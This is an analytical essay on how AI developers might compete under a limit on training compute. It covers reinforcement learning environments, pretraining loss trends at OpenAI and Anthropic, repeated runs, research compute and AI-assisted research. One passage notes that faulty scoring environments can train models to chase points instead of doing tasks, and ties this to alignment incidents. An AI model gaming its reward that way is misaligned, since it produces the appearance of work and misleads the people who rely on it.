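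The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models relies on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code that has to pass tests. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and they need harder ones as the model improves.

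When a limit covers the total FLOP of a run, developers must split that budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so they compete on how well they split it. Reinforcement learning doesn't count toward a limit on pretraining alone. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that developers under such a limit might hide ordinary next-token prediction in the reinforcement learning stage.

The tasks come in environments. An environment might be a code repository with tests or a simulated office computer, together with the program that scores the result. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心. A scoring mistake can train a model to chase points instead of doing the task, and Anthropic connects some of its recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. Building good environments takes engineers, subject experts and a lot of checking, none of which a FLOP limit restricts. If all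 developers have the same compute, those with more money and experience for this work gain an advantage.

The choice of training environments also affects where a model improves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such constrained settings. Two developers at the same compute limit could therefore build different environments, and each could have the better model for the kind of work it trained on.

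Reasoning models also use extra compute after training. Before answering, they write out working notes, called a chain of thought, and customers can often choose how much reasoning to pay for. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* lists five reasoning settings for GPT-5.2, from none to extra high. Output tokens cost $14 per million, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning cost $1.40. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this reasoning, so a developer with spare chips could get better answers by letting its model reason for longer.

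Any rival that can pay for the chips can use that option, so it depends more on money than on method. It may also have contributed less than people expected. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes that view in its title, where inference means running a finished model. A commenter there proposes a simple test. If customers or developers had to pay ever more per task, the cost of using models should rise faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

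### Nearly three years of almost flat loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the best public evidence of how much post-training can add. His series gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the probability the model typically gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40%.

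GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

Capability grew a lot in those years. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Another commenter, on *tdko's Shortform*, gives 92 minutes for o3 and 137 for GPT-5. The horizon grew tenfold in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss fell only from 0.904 to 0.902.

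Kaplan's reply compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks to the public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The table uses the figures 机器之心 reports but corrects the release date of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from September to 9 November. The losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
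|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
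| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a clearly better loss, while o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. If two developers in a race had both started from GPT-4o's base model, the one with o3's post-training would have been far ahead.

OpenAI's pretraining may have improved even though the loss stayed flat, because better methods can reach the same loss with a smaller model, which takes less compute to serve and to train with reinforcement learning. OpenAI credited GPT-5.2 partly to improvements in pretraining. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, one can't tell how much OpenAI's pretraining improved at equal compute.

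### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss then began to fall quickly. METR's Cotra and Denain fit two straight lines to the series and put the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The bend is clear, but the size of the speedup depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

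One explanation is that OpenAI was late. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that people in the industry knew OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and then increased the size of its runs several times in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra allow enough time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this is true but considers it the leading explanation.

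Under a compute limit, OpenAI couldn't repeat the gains that came from bigger runs, but it would keep those that came from research. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of gain.

The fall might also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text. The text is also all code, so if OpenAI's newer training mixes contain more code, loss would fall faster on this set than on ordinary prose. The improvement would still be real, but narrower than the curve suggests.

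Whatever the cause, broad capability scores didn't start rising faster when the loss started falling faster. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching change in trend in Epoch AI's index or in its own. This fits the scores in the table, where OpenAI's best score rose by about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, when the loss was flat. It rose by about 17 points a year between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes the steepest fall in loss.

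On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment and two colleagues offered a possible reason. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and using them better can improve benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill, because writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower the loss. The balance between better prediction and better use of tokens has shifted over time among OpenAI's models, so one may have become the main source of progress as the other slowed. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. If the note is right, developers with the same compute could reach the same capability in two quite different ways.

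### Anthropic's curve and the tokenizer problem

Anthropic's loss fell more evenly. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279 in February 2025, a fall of about 0.018 a year. Between then and April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250, the loss fell by 0.025 a year. Since April, it has fallen by about 0.022 a year if measured to November's Fable 5.2, the released Claude model with the lowest loss, or 0.043 if measured to the strongest internal model. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

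Anthropic's loss of 0.237 does not show a lead over OpenAI's 0.761, because each loss is an average per token and each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If two models give the same probability to a whole file, for a total loss of 900, but one company's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300, the models score 0.90 and 0.69. This gap is nearly as large as the fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, although neither model predicts the file any better.

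Dividing by the length of the text solves that part of the problem:

bits per byte = (L · T)/(B · ln 2)

where L is the loss per token, T is the number of tokens and B is the number of bytes in the text. But a comparison also requires the same text, because some text is much easier to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic used different private collections. A shared test set would work only if no developer had trained on it.

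A change of tokenizer can distort even one company's series of figures. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. The new tokenizer has about twice as many different tokens, which tend to be longer and so harder to predict. Without a correction, the switch would hide some of the progress since GPT-4 and make post-training's contribution look larger than it was.

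Comparisons within Anthropic's series avoid most of this trouble. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Fable 5.2 has almost the same loss, 0.237, but scores 179.4. The 3.6-point difference equals about three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's similar scale. So post-training can still produce a gain of this size, even after the very large gains of 2024 and 2025.

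### How far more reinforcement learning goes

Reinforcement learning is an expensive way to learn. If the model passes a task with probability p, finding out whether an attempt passed gives it at most

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time and only 0.08 when it passes 1% of the time. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model learns at most 0.0001 bits per token. The corresponding ceiling for pretraining is 11 to 16 bits, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's estimate, or more than 100,000 times as much. This overstates pretraining's advantage, since it is more useful to know that a proof works than to know which adjective a web page used. But as tasks grow from minutes to days, attempts get longer while many still end in a single pass or fail. Under a fixed budget, each lesson then costs more.

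OpenAI's gains fit a pattern of large early returns. Its models' capability score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by 6.5 from o1 to o3, while the loss stayed almost constant. These gains don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning compute, because OpenAI was also improving its tasks and letting models reason for longer. Epoch AI likewise notes that, across the industry, heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute at the time of use arrived within the same few months.

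xAI is a useful test, because it said that it spent similar amounts of compute on pretraining and reinforcement learning for Grok 4. Grok 4's time horizon was about the same as the 113 minutes of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and shorter than GPT-5's 137. The commenter who compiled these figures adds that xAI may simply have had weaker algorithms. Either way, a very large reinforcement learning budget did not put xAI ahead.

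A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued in 2025 that much of the speed-up in METR's trend could be a one-time gain. While reinforcement learning takes 1% of the compute, a developer can do ten times as much of it and increase total compute by only 9%. Once it takes half, the developer doesn't have enough compute for another tenfold increase. The commenter estimated that the whole effect might bring the longer trend forward by less than a year. Another comment there suggests that an undisclosed breakthrough might also have contributed, since time horizons had grown unusually slowly between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

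A simple model shows what this would mean under a compute limit. Suppose that doubling the compute for pretraining adds as much capability as doubling it for reinforcement learning. The best split of a fixed budget C is then half and half. A developer that puts a share x into reinforcement learning does only as well as a developer with the best split and a budget of

2·√(x·(1 − x))·C

| Share for reinforcement learning | Equivalent budget with the best split |
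|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% |

Being the first to move from 1% to 50% would be worth five times the compute. Estimates based on Mertens and colleagues' data suggest that a developer with a fivefold edge beats one otherwise equal rival 78% to 94% of the time. But a rival that moves to just 30% gets nearly all of the same benefit, so the advantage disappears soon after others understand what to do. The equal weights are an assumption, and developers don't publish the real ones. Other weights would change the best share, but small errors near it would still make little difference.

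Once every developer splits its compute roughly right, any remaining advantage would have to come from better environments and training methods, which rivals can't copy just by changing a budget.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic sped up

The timing of each company's progress gives some idea of how long a method advantage lasts. Epoch AI dates the near-doubling in the pace of its index to April 2024, and a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist later looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that only OpenAI sped up in 2024, which let it overtake the others and dominate the frontier for a while. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, and after its own speed-up it was again the faster of the two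 and caught up.

nostalgebraist asks why the second speed-up shouldn't be the same event as the first, arriving later: the move to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning at large scale. The frontier as a whole didn't speed up twice and end at four times its old pace. Each company doubled once.

If that is right, OpenAI's lead in method lasted a year or more. A developer that goes from about 7 points a year to 14 gains 7 points in a year on a rival that stays at 7. That is half a year of progress at the faster pace, and more than benchmark error would easily explain. A compute limit would have done little to prevent this gap, because the developer would mainly be using its compute differently. Once the rival adopts the same method, the gap stops growing, and the rival can close it by being better at something else.

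The dates don't fit this account neatly, though. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at software engineering in 2024 that people suspected Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning. It and its successor kept up with o1 on such tasks. Kaplan's figures also support the objection. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the capability score rose 10.5 points in eight months, or about 16 points a year, with no change in loss. Anthropic was evidently getting a lot out of post-training well before late 2025, although perhaps not yet at the scale nostalgebraist has in mind.

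The two speed-ups also differ in pretraining. OpenAI's loss stayed nearly constant during its 2024 speed-up, as one would expect if reinforcement learning caused it. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and April 2026, so better base models probably explain part of its later speed-up.

The competing explanation is that AI was by then helping to build AI. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's in 2024, when agents were too weak. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, expects a mixture of a jump in capability with the Mythos models and moderately faster progress afterward, as Anthropic used them internally. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the capability scores well. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay before using a new model internally improves later models, which makes it harder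 to credit Mythos with anything that began in 2025.

OpenAI's record somewhat supports nostalgebraist's reading. Its researchers also had capable coding agents in 2026, yet its capability scores show no second speed-up. Its loss did fall sharply, but gw's account of delayed runs and stored-up research explains the drop without assuming AI assistance. Late adoption of reinforcement learning and better pretraining therefore seem the likelier main cause of Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, though AI assistance may well have added to it during 2026. The cause affects how long a lead lasts. Rivals can copy a training method within a year or so, but a developer whose best internal model speeds up its research could use its lead to find the next method first.

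## Experiments, repeated training runs and researchers

A compute limit on each training run restricts the size of a run but not the number of runs. A developer with plenty of chips can therefore train several models at the limit and release the best one. It can also use the chips to run experiments that improve the next training run, or to run AI models that do some of the research.

### Several models at the limit

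Suppose two equally skilled developers train at the limit. One trains k₁ models and the other k₂, and the quality of each model is an independent draw from the same distribution. All k₁ + k₂ models are equally likely to be the best, so the developer with k₁ runs has the best one with probability

k₁/(k₁ + k₂)

Ten runs against one win 91% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee used a model of this kind in 1999 to study research tournaments, in which a sponsor pays a prize for the best invention. In 2003, Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe showed that such tournaments are equivalent to lottery contests, in which a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the tickets. Slightly outspending a rival therefore only slightly improves the odds of winning, whereas in an auction it would guarantee the win.

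If the bidders who value first place at 10 and 6 can buy as many tickets as they like, they spend 2.34 and 1.41, in proportion to those values, and the stronger bidder wins 62.5% of the time. It won 70% of auctions without a cap and 50% with a tight cap. So if runs are cheap enough for developers to buy many of them, a limit on the size of each run lets the stronger bidder keep more than half of the advantage it would lose under a tight cap on all spending.

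The formula gives the chance of winning but not the margin. If runs differed only in their random seed, as with the 3-billion-parameter models whose average scores ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, the best of ten would beat a typical run by about half a point, roughly the gain from 5% more compute. The developer with ten runs would have the better model 91% of the time, but few customers would notice the difference, and a rival that trained 10% more efficiently would still usually win.

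The more luck affects the result of each run, the larger the edge that repetition can make up for. If luck has as large an effect as the MMLU-Pro gap implies, a developer needs about three runs to have an even chance against a single run by a rival with a threefold edge. If luck has half that effect, the developer needs about ten.

The weakest assumption here is that the results of a developer's training runs are independent. The runs share the developer's code, data and mistaken beliefs about what works, so if one model does worse than expected, the others probably will too. The table shows a developer's chance of beating a rival's single run when all of the developer's models share part of the variance due to luck.

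| Number of runs | All luck independent | Half of it shared | Nine-tenths shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 62% | 55% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | 91% | 80% | 64% |

A developer can reduce the shared part by trying a different recipe in each run. It can also use riskier recipes, because only the best result counts. If its ten independent runs vary twice as much as the rival's, with the same average, it wins about 98% of the time. With only one run, the extra risk would leave its chance at 50%. Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute are pushed towards risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while the largest stick to proven recipes because a failed giant run costs so much. A limit on run size could make large developers less cautious, since each run would take up a smaller part of their budget.

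A developer also has to recognise its best model. If benchmark error is as large as the real variation between runs, picking the model with the highest score gives only about 70% of the gain from picking the best one. But successive runs can produce a larger gain than the formula gives, because the developer learns from each. It can also stop a bad run early and start again, at least if the limit doesn't count abandoned runs.

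### What the rest of the compute does

Developers already spend far more on research than on final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI and two Chinese companies, using stock-market filings and estimates of training compute. OpenAI's figures are for 2024, and the Chinese companies' figures cover 12-month periods ending in 2025.

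| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. If a limit had forced all three companies to train identical final models, OpenAI would still have had 24 times as much as Zhipu and 41 times as much as MiniMax for the rest of its research.

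The shares measure dollars, not FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. MiniMax's share includes the final run of its video model, Hailuo, and drops to 12.2% without that run.

Denain and Wu rightly treat three companies as too few to settle whether followers experiment less than leaders. They might experiment less because they can copy what has already worked for the leaders. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, but Zhipu's doesn't.

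Their method also gives a price for a run at the limit. The cost in dollars is

FLOP/(peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where peak speed is in FLOP per second and utilisation is the fraction of it that a run achieves. They assume Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴, utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining, and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then costs between $120 million and $560 million, or about $250 million with the middle values.

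Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how much of this goes to research. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, which doesn't describe a real company, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research. If OpenAI spent the same share, the $32 billion would pay for more than 100 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training 100 copies of the same model wouldn't make sense. Going from 10 runs to 100 raises the chance of beating a single rival run from 91% to 99%, and the best model improves by only about one standard deviation of the random variation between runs. An experiment that finds a better method improves every later run, so developers would probably use most of their spare compute for experiments.

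### Improvements that pay off only in large runs

Experiments are most useful when small trials predict the results of large runs, but for some important methods they don't. Researchers call a method scale-dependent if its efficiency gain grows with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes this gain with a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match the performance of the old method trained with compute C. The function is constant for an ordinary improvement and rises with C for a scale-dependent one.

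Their main example is the change from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute developers used in 2023 gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage.

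The other scale-dependent change they identify corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text, and it improved efficiency 3.7-fold at the same scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total reconstructed gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the other changes they tested improved efficiency less than twofold, and by about the same factor at every size.

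If a developer trains the same transformer design with more compute each year, its methods therefore appear to become about 63% more efficient annually when measured against LSTMs, even though nobody has invented anything. This kind of progress stops once a limit keeps the training runs from growing.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers would miss the gains that known methods bring in larger runs. They would also struggle to find new methods of this kind, because they would have no reason to try a method in a large run if it looked mediocre in a small one. Some of these methods might even worsen results in runs below a certain size.

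A compute limit might slow the growth of a leader's edge, but it wouldn't remove an edge from methods that already work at that scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought uses invented numbers to describe a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the gain rises steadily between those sizes, a developer that alone has the method would still have a threefold edge under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Only a far lower limit would make the method almost worthless.

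### How much progress continues at fixed compute

Davidson accepts that scale-dependence slows progress at fixed compute but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with recent methods rather than ten-year-old ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the gain appears to be slightly more than threefold. To correct for the larger run, the company can test the 2026 methods at the 2025 size. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. These numbers are also invented, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real ones.

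Historical estimates allow for a larger effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Gundlach's group that put the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, a developer whose methods were a year ahead of a rival's would have a 1.5-fold or 2.5-fold edge. By the estimates based on Mertens and colleagues' data, that developer would win 58% to 65% of the time with the smaller edge and 67% to 81% with the larger one. A compute limit near today's frontier would probably put the yearly gain between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold, since developers could keep improving methods for runs of that size but couldn't benefit from making the runs bigger.

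There is also evidence of fast progress on small models. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has since fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all progress depends on larger runs, although some of the time saved may come from code that runs the same operations faster. Under a limit counted in FLOP, faster code saves money and calendar time but doesn't improve the final model.

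Gundlach and colleagues tested methods only up to 2023 and did not test better data or reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore a good reason to expect slower progress in model design under a compute limit, but they provide little evidence about the methods that have mattered most since 2024.

### Researchers and what they carry with them

A FLOP limit doesn't restrict hiring, and people were already a large expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and that the total staff of frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A developer that can't buy a bigger run has more money left for salaries. But few people have experience with frontier training, and others would need years to gain it, so at first the extra money would mostly raise the pay of those who already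 have it.

Researchers' pay had already risen very high without a compute limit. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta executives disputed that such offers were typical. At the prices above, one such bonus would pay for about 40% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be well worth the money if the researcher improved every later model by a few percent, but not if the researcher left after a year.

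Many employees leave AI developers within two years. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees to the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Some people later return to a former employer, as Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two founders of the startup Thinking Machines, did when they rejoined OpenAI in January 2026.

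Hiring moves both skill and knowledge between developers, which can have opposite effects on a race at the compute limit. A skilled researcher can work for only one developer at a time, so the leader's edge grows if it hires the best people from its rivals. But researchers who leave take knowledge with them, and their old employer keeps it too. When a developer that is behind hires from the leader, the gap shrinks even if the leader replaces the person the next day. If the leader has a threefold edge and a few departures let a rival close half the gap on a logarithmic scale, the edge falls to 1.7-fold, and the leader's chance of having the better model falls from 70–86% to about 61–70%.

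*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some innovations depend on a company's own data or on its particular combination of models, hardware and software. A researcher who moves to a rival may know that a method works but be unable to rebuild the system that makes it work. Knowing that it works still saves the rival many failed experiments. Denain and Wu make the same point about rumours, since a developer can focus its efforts just from learning that something is possible.

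Developers evidently think this kind of knowledge is worth protecting. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

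### AI systems as researchers

That assessment is the best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up the work of an AI company. METR's team spent 11 weeks on it, from August to October, held about 15 interviews with employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

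Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

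Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits the view that Anthropic's initial acceleration came largely from reinforcement learning and better pretraining, with AI assistance becoming the main cause during 2026. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

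Anthropic's own figures point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In August, its public risk report put the overall speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. The data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but Anthropic uses a doubling as a threshold in its safety policy.

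To double the overall pace, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows at its old rate, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of this is due to AI, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
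2. Better methods need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. That brings the estimate to about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold productivity gain from internal models. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

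The first of these steps also gives a rough estimate of a compute limit's effect. If efficiency has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, then growth in training compute supplied between a third and a half of the old pace. A limit would remove only that part, so Anthropic would progress at 1.5 to 1.7 times its old pace instead of twice, provided its methods kept improving as quickly in runs of fixed size.

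Not everyone gives AI most of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D compute grew in step with AI's help, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since experiments are a separate use. But the argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, while METR saw internal data that isn't public. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on each run wouldn't address a major cause of the acceleration, which is why the post favours restricting R&D compute.

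Google DeepMind's experience suggests that AI assistance doesn't automatically speed up a developer's progress. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two accounts may describe different periods or different measures. If AI assistance helps some developers much more than others, skill at using it is another advantage that an equal compute limit wouldn't remove.

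### Whether the leader pulls away

A developer with a stronger model could use it to do better research, and so build an even stronger one. Whether this makes its lead grow depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues study a related question, whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

(return to research) × (research gain per point) × (points per gain in efficiency) > 1

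The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is estimated at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index, so the condition holds if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. The rough estimate is 9%, which is below that threshold.

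The same threshold applies to two developers with equal staff, research compute and training compute. If one leads by 3 points and each point makes research 9% more productive, the leader's research is about 30% more productive than its rival's. But its methods are also 1.6 times as efficient, which makes further gains about 1.6 times as hard to find when the return to research is 1. The leader therefore improves about 18% more slowly than its rival, and the gap narrows even if the rival copies nothing. If each point were worth 20%, the leader would improve about 9% faster and its lead would grow.

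The 9% may be out of date, since it comes from a paper published before METR's assessment. Cunningham and colleagues themselves find that the figure has been rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from the assessment that each step in capability adds much more research labour than he used to think. He is less sure about the rest of the loop. A doubled pace is evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and the doubling doesn't show how much of the progress depends on ever larger runs.

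Developers won't have equal research compute, and AI makes that difference more important. A company can't hire a thousand experienced researchers in a month, but it can run a thousand more copies of its model if it has the chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. They also give a way to compare better models with more copies, based on older estimates which imply that one point on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. A 3-point lead is therefore worth about 1.6 to 2.5 times as many copies, so a follower 3 points behind could more than make up for its weaker model if it had three times the leader's compute for running copies.

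Rivals can use the leader's released models for some of their research, so part of the leader's advantage comes from models it hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, because public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability followed by progress at the usual rate. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2, its best released model. At 9% per point, researchers with the internal model would be about 80% more productive than those with only Fable 5.2. Anthropic's main rivals also have strong internal models, so its real advantage over them is probably much smaller.

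Present estimates suggest that if developers had equal research compute, the leader's advantage at the compute limit would shrink slowly, and faster when researchers changed jobs or methods leaked. If the leader had several times as many research chips as its rivals, it would probably pull away, because it could use them for extra final runs, more experiments and more AI researchers.

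## Training speed and release timing

A compute limit restricts how many operations a developer can use to train a model, but not how quickly the developer can carry them out. A developer with more chips can finish the same run sooner and might use or release its model months before a rival finishes training.

### How long a run takes

Training time is the total FLOP divided by the number of chips and by the useful FLOP per second each chip delivers. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the run takes about 289 days on 100,000 chips and 29 days on a million. Both runs use about 694 million chip-hours, so they cost the same at the same hourly price, but the faster one requires ten times as many chips at once.

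A lower limit shrinks this advantage. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same two developers need 29 days and 2.9 days, so the gap between them falls from 260 days to 26.

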